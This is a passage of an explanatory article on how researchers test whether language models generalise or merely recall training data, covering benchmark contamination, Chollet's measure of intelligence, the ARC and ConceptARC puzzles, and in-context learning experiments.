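# Testing language models on problems they have not seen: generalisation, novelty and in-context learning as measures of general intelligence

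## Why a correct answer may show memory and not intelligence

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Since 2019, researchers have built tests of whether AI systems, especially language models, can solve problems unlike those in their training data or mostly reproduce what was in their training text.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both score 92% on the same exam. One worked through every question, and the other had seen the answer key, but their scores don't show which student did which. A teacher could at least ask them what they had read beforehand. It is harder to check what a language model has seen, because it is trained on trillions of words and the company that gathered them usually doesn't disclose the sources.

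### How a model learns from text

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In the long first stage of training, pre-training, the model receives stretches of this text and repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. After each error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network, to make the right continuation more likely. Developers then adjust the weights further in a shorter stage, post-training, using selected examples and rewards for good answers. The weights normally stay fixed when people use the trained model.

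In one arithmetic problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, puts four into muffins and sells the rest at $2 each, and the task is to work out how much she earns each day. Nine eggs remain, so the answer is $18. If this problem and its solution are in the training text, training adjusts the weights to make "18" more likely when the model reaches the answer. Two different changes could have this effect. The weights could come to link these particular sentences with "18", or they could come to carry out the subtraction and multiplication. Either change improves the prediction, which is all that pre-training measures.

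A language model much smaller than its training text could still have memorised the answers to a test. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, some two hundred times as much. Such a model cannot have stored all of that text word for word, but it has ample room for an exam of a few thousand questions.

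Memorisation is success that depends on the same item, or a close variant, having appeared in the training data. Generalisation is success on cases that differ from that data, and its degree depends on how much they differ. The output alone often does not show which has occurred. Morris and colleagues give the example of 2<sup>100</sup>, which has 31 digits. A model that prints it correctly may have stored the digits or calculated them.

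Their own solution is to measure memory in bits. They compare the model under study with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of how such text comes about. If *p* is the probability that the studied model gives to a passage, and *r* is the probability that the reference model gives to it, then

memorised bits ≈ log<sub>2</sub>( max(*p*, *r*) / *r* ).

If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 1 in 2<sup>60</sup> and the studied model gives it 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, the studied model holds 40 bits of information about that passage that general knowledge does not supply. In the duck problem, the "18" would add almost no such bits, because any model that can do arithmetic could fill it in. A model that could predict that Janet puts exactly four eggs into muffins would be showing memory. The definition is clear, but using it requires a trusted reference model and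 access to the probabilities. Most tests of commercial models instead try to control what goes into the question.

### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a standard test for models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat it in *Measuring what Matters* as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. The duck problem comes from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics questions. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is to answer word problems. The metric is an exact match with the correct answer, so a model that answers "18" gets the point however it arrived at that number.

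Benchmarks become saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the index exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index is near 1 when the leading scores are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. Leading scores can also be close together far below the maximum, which the paper calls stagnation, so the index has to be read alongside the scores. As with a single correct answer, a saturated test may mean that the models have acquired the skill or that the questions leaked into their training data.

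Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, warned that a model trained on text from the internet might have seen its test questions during training. Contamination can be accidental. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list the ways it happens. Automatic data collection picks up the benchmark's own files, its questions are repeated in blog posts and teaching materials, and they end up in sets of practice questions used for post-training. Some developers also add test items on purpose to raise their models' scores.

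### One problem, four histories

What a correct answer to the duck problem is worth depends on what the training text contained.

If the training text contained the exact question with its answer, a model could answer correctly from recall alone. A small change to the question would expose this. With 17 eggs the answer is $20, but a model that has only memorised the original answer still writes "18". Memory of this sort can be very narrow. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on text with test questions inserted and found that a single copy could raise accuracy on those questions, mostly without improving it on other questions from the same test. Training text that contains the question without its answer is a lesser problem. When Brown and colleagues inspected overlaps between GPT-3's training text and three reading tests, they found that the training text contained the source passages but not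 the pairs of questions and answers.

The training text may instead have contained only a paraphrase of the problem. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote one in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, in which the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three for her "morning meal". The numbers and the answer are the same. A model that matches meaning as well as wording can still answer the original problem from memory, but a filter that looks for shared runs of words misses the paraphrase.

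If the training data contained no version of the problem about Janet and her ducks, but did contain thousands of school problems in which someone starts with a quantity, uses some of it and sells the rest, a correct answer would require the model to see that the method applies and to carry it out on new numbers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in two Cohere models. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. For simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the influential documents often showed how to do a calculation but almost never contained the answer. For factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, they contained the answer far more often. The search covered only a sample of the training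 text and only kinds of mathematics that the models already did well, so it shows that models can work from a method, but not how often they do.

Researchers disagree about whether this history counts as a kind of leak. A training problem might describe a baker who makes 20 rolls, keeps five, gives away six and sells the rest at $3 each. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, would call this a semantic duplicate of the duck problem, because learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. If training on such duplicates helps with new questions from the same benchmark but not with related benchmarks, they call the result shallow generalisation. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses a broader definition of a leak, which includes any training on items drawn from the same pool as the test. For Angulo and colleagues, the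 answer depends on what the test is meant to measure, which seems right. A school arithmetic test is supposed to reward practice on similar problems, but that practice is a flaw if the score is offered as evidence of general reasoning.

In the last history, the training text contained neither the question nor the method. The duck problem fits this case only with an added condition. If the market numbers Janet's nine eggs and pays $2 only for those whose number, spelled out in English, contains the letter "e", she earns $12 for eggs one, three, five, seven, eight and nine. Probably nobody had set that problem before, but it combines ordinary parts, namely spelling, counting and multiplying. A problem with no familiar parts would be unreadable, so novelty always lies in how the parts combine, and a tester has to decide how much novelty is enough.

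### Learning from the prompt

A model that applies the egg rule has learned it from the question itself. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means picking up a task or fact from the prompt with no change to the model's weights. The term became common with GPT-3. Brown and colleagues made up a word, "Gigamuru", told GPT-3 that it meant a type of Japanese musical instrument, and asked for a sentence that used it. Earlier in the prompt, they included other invented words, each with a definition and an example sentence, to show the model what was wanted. GPT-3 wrote about having a Gigamuru that an uncle had given as a gift, and loving to play it at home.

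The meaning of "Gigamuru" came from the prompt, since the word had none anywhere else. Nearly everything else in the sentence came from training, including English grammar and the facts that people play instruments and uncles give presents. The prompt did not change the model's weights, so a new conversation must include the definition again for the model to use the word with that meaning. Brown and colleagues were unsure how much a model learns from a prompt and how much it recognises from training, and researchers studied this question for the next several years.

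### The inference and where it can fail

Tests of this kind all rely on the inference that if a model cannot have memorised a problem, solving it shows an ability to generalise. A correct answer can come from luck, from memory or from working the problem out. Asking many questions makes luck unlikely and using new ones rules out memory, which leaves working the problem out. François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence in terms of how efficiently a system acquires new skills, gave the best-known version of this argument.

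Solving a new item is evidence that a model has the ability being tested, but a model with that ability may still fail for another reason. For example, about a fifth of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a particular format, which can be hard for a model to produce.

One reason to doubt a correct answer is that the problem may not be new. In the Science News feature *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya quotes the computer scientist Erik Arakelyan, who says that nobody outside a company can prove or disprove contamination unless the company releases its training data. Even when the data are open, searching them can miss most duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tried the standard filters on the semantic duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. An author's own sense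 of originality is also a poor guide. For example, someone might invent a problem in which a buyer sets Janet's eggs in a ring and takes away every second one until a single egg remains, without realising that this is the Josephus problem, a standard textbook exercise.

The usual protection is a held-out set of test items that the examiners keep from developers. This helps, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even benchmarks with restricted access can enter training data indirectly, for instance when one model learns from another's output. Angulo and colleagues add that secrecy prevents only one of five causes of inflated scores. A secret medical exam may be based on published case reports that are in the training data. The training data may also include the outcome that a question asks the model to predict. New questions may follow a familiar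 pattern. And a model with web access may look up the answer during the exam.

The other doubt is whether the item requires the ability being tested. Bean and colleagues use the psychological term construct validity for how well a score supports claims about what a test is meant to measure. An entirely new item can still lack this validity. Ananya describes a test of common sense in which a tree crashes through a roof and the model must say what "it" refers to in "I have to get it repaired". Even if the sentence is new, people write about repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees, so a model can answer from that association without understanding the accident. The duck problem can also be solved without understanding eggs or markets. Taking the first number, subtracting the next two and multiplying by the last gives the right answer to every version with new numbers.

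A cure for one of these doubts tends to aggravate the other. School arithmetic measures something people recognise and care about, and the internet is full of it. The rule about the letter "e" is almost certainly new, but it is hard to say what a model that follows it has shown, beyond the ability to follow odd rules about eggs. Researchers have tried five main ways of securing novelty, and each strikes this balance differently:

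- New rules: the solver sees a few worked examples of a puzzle, infers the rule that its author made up, and applies it to a fresh case.
- Altered problems: the tester changes the names, the numbers or a basic convention in a familiar problem, for instance by asking for addition in base nine, so that a remembered answer no longer fits.
- Later or secret questions: the examiners write the questions after the model's training has ended, or keep them off the public internet.
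- Invented knowledge: the prompt supplies words, facts or rules that exist nowhere else, and the questions depend on them.
- Unexplained games: the player enters a game without instructions and has to discover by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning.

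## 2019 to 2023: intelligence as efficient learning, and the first ARC puzzles

The best-known puzzles with new rules came out of an attempt to define intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then at Google, objected that AI researchers judged their systems by skill at particular tasks, such as chess and video games. He accepted that skill is good evidence of intelligence in people, because a strong chess player must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. But a machine can play well without having learned anything. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using methods its engineers had built for chess. Neither the program nor the know-how behind it carried over to anything except similar board games.

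### How developers can buy skill

In Chollet's terms, developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge, as IBM did, or with training data. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its opening to the public, players well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

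The extreme case is a lookup table that stores situations with the right move for each, and in a new situation copies the move from the most similar stored one. With enough recorded play, such a table could master any video game. More data would fill in the gaps between stored situations, but the table would never get better at handling a situation unlike any of them.

Chollet therefore graded systems by how far they can generalise beyond the situations they have met. A noughts-and-crosses program that lists every possible position does not generalise at all, because no position is new to it. Local generalisation covers new cases of a familiar kind, as when a program trained on photographs of cats and dogs labels new photographs of them. Broad generalisation covers unforeseen situations across a whole area of activity. A household robot would show it by making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.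 Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and Chollet found it only in humans and possibly other intelligent animals. In 2019 he placed deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models, at the local level.

A problem can also be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. In the 1960s, the program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Its author had already worked out the abstract form of such puzzles and written the solution into the code, so most of the intelligence was the author's. Chollet uses "system-centric generalisation" for success on cases that are new only to the system, and "developer-aware generalisation" for success on cases that are also new to its developers. He wanted a test of general intelligence to measure developer-aware generalisation.

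### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Slightly simplified in its notation, his formula is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *p*<sub>*C*</sub> · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ].

Three of the terms measure information by the length of computer programs. *H*(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*, and *H*(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y* as input. *S* is the shortest program that does a task well enough to count as solving it.

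- *ω*, the task value, is the weight that the examiner gives to the task, and *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- *C* is a curriculum, one possible course of training, and *p*<sub>*C*</sub> is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to *θ*, so a system that gets there half the time loses half the credit.
- *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, is *H*(*S* | *S*<sub>train</sub>, system at the start) / *H*(*S*), where *S*<sub>train</sub> is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases. It is the share of the solution that neither the training cases nor the untrained system supplies.
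- *P*, the priors, is [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | system at the start)] / *H*(*S*), the share of the solution that the developers built in. Knowledge that has no bearing on the task does not count.
- *E*, the experience, adds up, over all training steps, how much each step could have told the system about *S* that it did not yet know, and divides the total by *H*(*S*).

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both points is "true if above zero". The test point, −0.1, is true, so this rule fails. A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. This program is longer, and the extra length is needed to handle cases that training did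 not include.

The effect of experience is easiest to see with two learners that end up equally skilled. Suppose the shortest adequate program for a new game is 1,000 bits long. Both learners start with 200 of those bits built in, so *P* is 0.2. Both go through the same ten practice rounds ten times. Each round contains 40 useful bits, making 400 in all. The remaining 400 bits of the program concern situations that never come up in practice, so *GD* is 0.4.

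The fast learner absorbs all 40 bits of a round the first time it sees it, so repeats add nothing and its experience over the ten rounds is 400 bits, or 0.4. The slow learner absorbs only 4 bits each time. A round therefore contains 40 bits that are new to it the first time, 36 the second time and so on down to 4, which adds up to 220 bits per round and 2,200 for all ten, or 2.2. If both learners reach the required skill, and value times skill is 1, the fast learner scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), about 0.67, and the slow learner scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 2.2), about 0.17. The fast learner is therefore four times as intelligent on this task. A third system, whose developers had written in the whole 1,000-bit program, would play just as well but score zero, because the task would have no generalisation difficulty for it.

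Nobody can apply the formula exactly to a real system, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that prints a given output. The examiner also chooses the value of each task, and Chollet chose to value what matters to humans. He left out computing time and energy, which he thought others might add. Even sympathetic readers have had mixed reactions to the definition. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. The formula still implies that an examiner should state what prior knowledge the test assumes, limit practice, and set tasks that the developers have never seen.

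### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's own attempt at such a test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, since renamed ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept hidden. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The solver gets three attempts to construct the whole output grid, including its height and width, and every cell must be correct.

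Here is a small puzzle in this format, invented for illustration, where 0 is black, 1 is blue, 2 is red, 3 is green and 4 is yellow.

```
          input         output

first     2 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
          2 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
          0 3 3 3       0 3 3 3

second    2 2 0 0       2 2 0 0
          2 2 0 0       2 2 0 0
          0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
          0 3 3 3       0 0 0 0

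test      4 4 4 4 4     ?
          0 0 0 0 0
          0 0 1 1 0
          0 0 1 1 0
```

From the first pair alone, the rule could be to delete the red shape, the upper shape or the smaller shape. In the second pair, the same green bar disappears and the red shape above it stays, which rules out colour and position. The smaller shape disappears in both pairs, with two cells against three in the first and three against four in the second. In the test, the blue square has four cells and the yellow bar has five, so the answer is the yellow bar alone on a black grid. The rule "keep a square if there is one, otherwise keep the horizontal bar" also fits both demonstrations, but it would wrongly keep the blue square in the test.

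The puzzle needs no language and no schooling, but it does need some knowledge. The solver has to see touching cells of one colour as a single thing, and to compare small numbers. Chollet took his list of permitted knowledge from a theory in developmental psychology, which holds that humans start life with a few systems of core knowledge. ARC assumes four such priors:

- Objects hold together, persist when something hides them, and affect one another by contact.
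- Some things act as agents with goals. Chollet thought this prior useful for ARC but perhaps not strictly necessary.
- Small quantities can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has a basic geometry, with lines, symmetry, rotation, and an inside and an outside.

Chollet reported that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle, and he expected a typical person to solve most of them. A later study found that people averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. Chollet acknowledged limitations in his test. Psychologists do not agree on what is innate, nobody had shown that an ARC score predicts anything outside ARC, and the puzzles might overlap enough to allow some unintelligent shortcut. He hoped a public contest would reveal any such shortcut.

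### The 2020 contest

That contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on a later version of the test, 913 teams competed for $20,000 in prizes. The winning program, by Johan Sokrates Wind, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force.

*Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) describes how the program works. Wind wrote 142 functions by hand, each of which changes a grid or part of a grid in a fixed way. The program applies these functions to a puzzle's input grids, then to the results, building a branching network of candidate outputs. When a chain of functions turns the demonstration inputs into the right outputs, the program applies it to the test input. One of Wind's functions splits a grid into its separate shapes, and another picks out the shape with the most non-black cells. If the shapes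 keep their places in the grid, those two steps solve the puzzle above.

Such a search finds only short chains of functions, because the number of possible chains grows quickly with length. With 142 functions, there are about 2.9 million chains of three steps and about 400 million of four. Wind extended the method by also trying each puzzle with its grids flipped or its colours swapped, but did not think the solution brought artificial general intelligence closer.

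The result is a problem for ARC as a measure of intelligence. Wind had not seen the hidden puzzles, so solving a fifth of them showed modest developer-aware generalisation. But the 142 functions are priors in Chollet's sense, and an ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, with no deduction for priors. Chollet had himself suggested searching for programs, but he had imagined a general language of core knowledge and a solver that reused what had worked on earlier puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a later contest, concluded that basic brute-force search could technically have scored 49% as early as 2020. If so, nearly half the puzzles could be solved without the ability the test was meant to detect. The other half took longer to solve, but *PotARCin* (2026) notes that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, have since brought ARC-AGI-1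 close to saturation.

### ConceptARC

Solving an ARC puzzle also doesn't show that the solver understood the idea behind it. A program might pick out the larger shape in one puzzle without having a concept of "larger" that it could use in the next. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) therefore tested each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "same and different", with ten puzzles, each with three test grids. In one "same and different" puzzle, the solver must keep only shapes that match. In another, it must keep only lines that run in the same direction, and in a third, it must compare the two halves of a grid. They also made the puzzles easier than Chollet's, because a test that is too hard can hide real progress.

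They gave the 480 test grids to 415 people recruited online, to Wind's program and to GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time. Each had three guesses per grid. The table shows the percentage of grids solved for six of the concepts and overall.

| Concept | People | 2020 contest winner | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend to boundary | 93 | 77 | 7 |
| Top and bottom (2D) | 95 | 60 | 23 |
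| Count | 88 | 60 | 13 |
| Centre | 94 | 50 | 33 |
| Copy | 94 | 23 | 23 |
| Order | 83 | 27 | 27 |
| All 16 concepts | 91 | 52 | 19 |

People did well on every concept. Scores for Wind's program ranged from 77% on extending lines to 23% on copying shapes, as one might expect from a fixed set of tools. People's mistakes were often close to the right answer, such as copying a shape to the right place but erasing the original, while the programs' mistakes were harder to understand.

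The human score of 91% is for attentive adults with three guesses. Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of their 482 recruits, who gave empty or nonsensical explanations or failed the simplest puzzles. On their first guess, people scored 73%.

### Do grids handicap a text model?

People saw the puzzles as coloured pictures, but GPT-4 received them as rows of numbers. In that form, a horizontal line is an unbroken run of one digit, but the cells of a vertical line are separated, with one in each row. GPT-4 might have failed because it could not find the shapes, even if it could have reasoned about them.

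Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) found good evidence that this happened in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. They made simple puzzles in two versions, one with the shapes lying along a row and one turned by 90 degrees. In one set of 50, GPT-4 solved 46 of the horizontal puzzles and one of the vertical ones. When a separate program listed the objects in each grid, GPT-4 solved 49 of the vertical puzzles. On 50 of the easier ARC puzzles, the same help raised its score from 13 to 23.

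However, the program gave GPT-4 a lot of help. Seeing a grid as a set of objects is one of the core knowledge priors, and the program chose the way of dividing each grid that best suited the puzzle's solution. Even with this help, GPT-4 failed more than half of the 50 easy puzzles, and the number it solved across all 400 of ARC's training puzzles rose only from 81 to 97. The format caused some of the failures, but most had some other cause.

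Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, answered the objection in two ways. They wrote a fuller prompt with a worked example, which raised GPT-4's score on ConceptARC to 33%. They also gave the 48 simplest puzzles as pictures to GPT-4V, a version of the model that accepts images. GPT-4V solved at most 25% of them, against 69% for GPT-4 working from text and 95% for people. This suggests that text was not the main obstacle, but GPT-4V could not reliably describe the grids it was shown, so it may have failed at seeing them rather than at reasoning.

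*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ConceptARC, asking for the rule as well as the finished grid and allowing one guess per grid. The model scored 77% when the puzzles were given as text, slightly above the human score of 73%. It scored 6% when they were given as pictures, or 29% when it could run code to analyse them. With code, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the picture puzzles, so it sometimes understood a puzzle but got the grid wrong.

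On text, by contrast, accuracy overstated how often models had found the intended rule. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the demonstrations by accident, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle the solver had to remove the top and bottom shapes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, although the numbers are only labels for colours. The comparison with people is rough, because Beger and colleagues could not classify about a fifth of the human explanations, and people looking at pictures had no colour numbers to mislead them. The results are still a reason not to treat a correct grid as proof that a model found the intended idea.

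ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, on the same 16 concepts. They tested only open-weight models, which averaged 54% on the original puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Contamination could explain part of the gap, but some of the new puzzles may be harder. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the new grids. It got at least one of the ten grids right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, which suggests that it often had a rule that worked for only some of the grids.

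Mondorf and colleagues also trained a very small network from scratch on the new puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58%, well ahead of every language model they tested. In Chollet's terms, the extra examples increased the network's skill but did not make it a more efficient learner.

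## 2020 to 2024: do models learn from the prompt or recognise what they already know?

In an ARC puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few worked examples. With GPT-3, in 2020, worked examples also became a normal way to give a language model a task. Brown and colleagues used "few-shot prompting" for prompts that contain several worked examples, usually between 10 and 100, and end with a new case for the model to complete. One-shot prompting uses a description of the task and a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses the description alone. All three are forms of in-context learning, unlike test-time training, a later method that briefly updates the model's weights on the task's examples.

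To test how much examples in the prompt help, Brown and colleagues distorted 10,000 common English words in five ways and asked GPT-3 to restore them. One distortion put a random space or punctuation mark between the letters, turning "succession" into "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 restored 8% of these words from a description alone, 45% after one example and 67% after a hundred. When letters were moved from the end of the word to the front, as in "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", the scores were 4%, 22% and 38%. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-3 learned the tasks from the prompt, since it could rarely do them without examples and such strings are unlikely to appear in training text. GPT-3 restored fewer than 1% of words spelled backwards, with or without examples.

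Arithmetic was a less clear case. Given examples, GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right, and a search of its training text found only 17 of the 2,000 test sums, so it was not recalling answers. But its training text had certainly included addition, so the examples may only have shown it which familiar task to perform.

Brown and colleagues described a range from recognising a task the model practised in training, through adapting to an unfamiliar format, to learning a skill from scratch. They thought tasks with scrambled words or invented words such as "Gigamuru" were probably close to learning from scratch, while a skill like translation must come from training. They added that nobody knows how much people learn from scratch either.

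### Two explanations and how to separate them

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two ends of this range. In task recognition, the examples show the model which of its existing skills to use. In task learning, the model picks up a new link between inputs and answers from the way the examples pair them. A model that relies on recognition alone needs to see what the inputs look like and what the possible answers are, but not which answer goes with which input. In symbols, for a new input *x* and examples (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>) to (*x*<sub>*k*</sub>, *y*<sub>*k*</sub>), recognition alone means that

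*p*(*y* | *x*, the pairs) = *p*(*y* | *x*, the inputs, the labels).

An experimenter can therefore alter the labels and see whether the model's answers change. The table shows four ways of labelling the examples in an invented prompt that asks for the sentiment of film reviews.

| Text in the prompt | True labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | positive | negative | negative | bar |
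| Two hours I will never get back | negative | negative | positive | foo |
| The cast is superb | positive | positive | negative | bar |
| Dull from start to finish | negative | positive | positive | foo |
| New case: A joy to watch | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Answer by recognition alone | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
| Answer by learning the pairing | positive | a guess | negative | bar |

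When the examples in the prompt have true labels, a model can answer "positive" to a positive review either by recognising sentiment analysis or by learning from the examples, so ordinary test scores cannot separate the two. When the labels are flipped, a model that follows them answers "negative", while one that recognises the task but ignores the labels still answers "positive". Researchers usually score answers against the true labels, so following the flipped ones lowers the score. A model that gets 80% right with true labels would get 20% if it reversed every answer.

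### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

Early results suggested that models recognise what they already know. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, though they tested GPT-3 and one other large model on only six of the sets. Each prompt normally had 16 examples. When random labels replaced the correct ones, nearly all the models' scores fell by between 0 and 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

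When a task has only two possible labels, random labels are right half the time, so Min and colleagues also tested prompts in which every label was wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept at least 92% of the benefit of having examples. In the fourth, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. The examples apparently helped by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were available.

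Larger models were more likely to follow examples with wrong labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google gave models prompts with 16 examples of each class and flipped a growing share of the labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with true labels and 22.5% when all of them were flipped. Reversing every one of its original answers would have given 9.7%, so the model mostly followed the examples over the ordinary meaning of the words. Google's largest PaLM models also fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, to as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, and smaller models hardly changed their answers.

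Wei and colleagues also used the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", which reduced accuracy a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. On a task that involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights did no better than chance with these labels, while the 540-billion-weight model did well above chance.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, had a mixed effect. Flan-PaLM, the tuned version of PaLM, did better than the original with meaningless labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest model, but it never fell below chance with flipped labels. A model trained on many correctly labelled tasks may have good reason to treat "negative" beside a glowing review as a mistake, so this is not necessarily a failure to learn. Such training does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 belongs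 to a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

A label's usual meaning can still influence a model when a long prompt contradicts it. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models were usually significantly worse at learning flipped labels than ordinary ones, even with as many examples as the prompt could hold.

Pan and colleagues compared true, random and meaningless labels on 16 datasets, using three model families: GPT-3 and Meta's OPT and LLaMA. Even a label such as "0" can hint at the answer, because models associate it with negative reviews, so the researchers drew a new assignment of numbers to classes for every prompt. They also removed any wording that revealed the task.

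Scores with random labels, used to measure recognition, were above chance even for the smallest models. With eight examples, a GPT-3 model of 350 million weights scored about 10 points above guessing. These scores stayed flat as models grew and prompts lengthened, while scores with meaningless labels, used to measure learning, rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers as with true labels. This explains much of the disagreement, since most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used 16 examples and models of 13 billion weights or fewer.

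Learning that "bar" goes with good reviews is a modest kind of learning, because a model that already separates good reviews from bad only has to work out which new name goes with which old class. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that a model might be mapping the examples back onto concepts from training, which could be called an advanced form of recognition. Their results fit that reading, since meaningless labels helped less with harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. The label experiments show that large models use the pairing of inputs and answers, but they cannot show that the underlying distinction is new to the model.

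### Regression, where the training tasks are known

To establish that a task is new to a model, an experimenter has to know every task in its training data, which is impossible with internet text but easy with numerical tasks the experimenter generates. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, only on linear functions. Each input was a list of 20 random numbers, and a hidden rule multiplied each number by its own coefficient and added up the results. With lists of two, for example, the pairs (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1 reveal the coefficients 2 and −1, so the answer for (3, 1) is 5. With lists of 20, it takes 20 such examples to determine the rule.

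The network was trained on prompts with constantly changing coefficients, then tested on prompts with coefficients that were not in its training data. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples in the prompt and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard method for such problems, has no error with 20 or more examples.

The network had learned a general procedure for working out coefficients from examples, since memory cannot account for this result. It had seen 32 million sets of coefficients in training, and even the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained on only 10,000 sets, the best match would have given an error of 0.5, yet the network did about as well as before.

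Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many training tasks a network needs before it acquires such a procedure. They used lists of eight numbers, added random noise to the answers and trained networks on a fixed number *M* of coefficient sets, **w**<sub>1</sub> to **w**<sub>*M*</sub>. They then compared each network with two ideal methods.

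The ideal recogniser assumes that the new task is one of the *M* training tasks. It estimates the coefficients as a weighted average of the training sets, in which the weight of **w**<sub>*i*</sub> is proportional to

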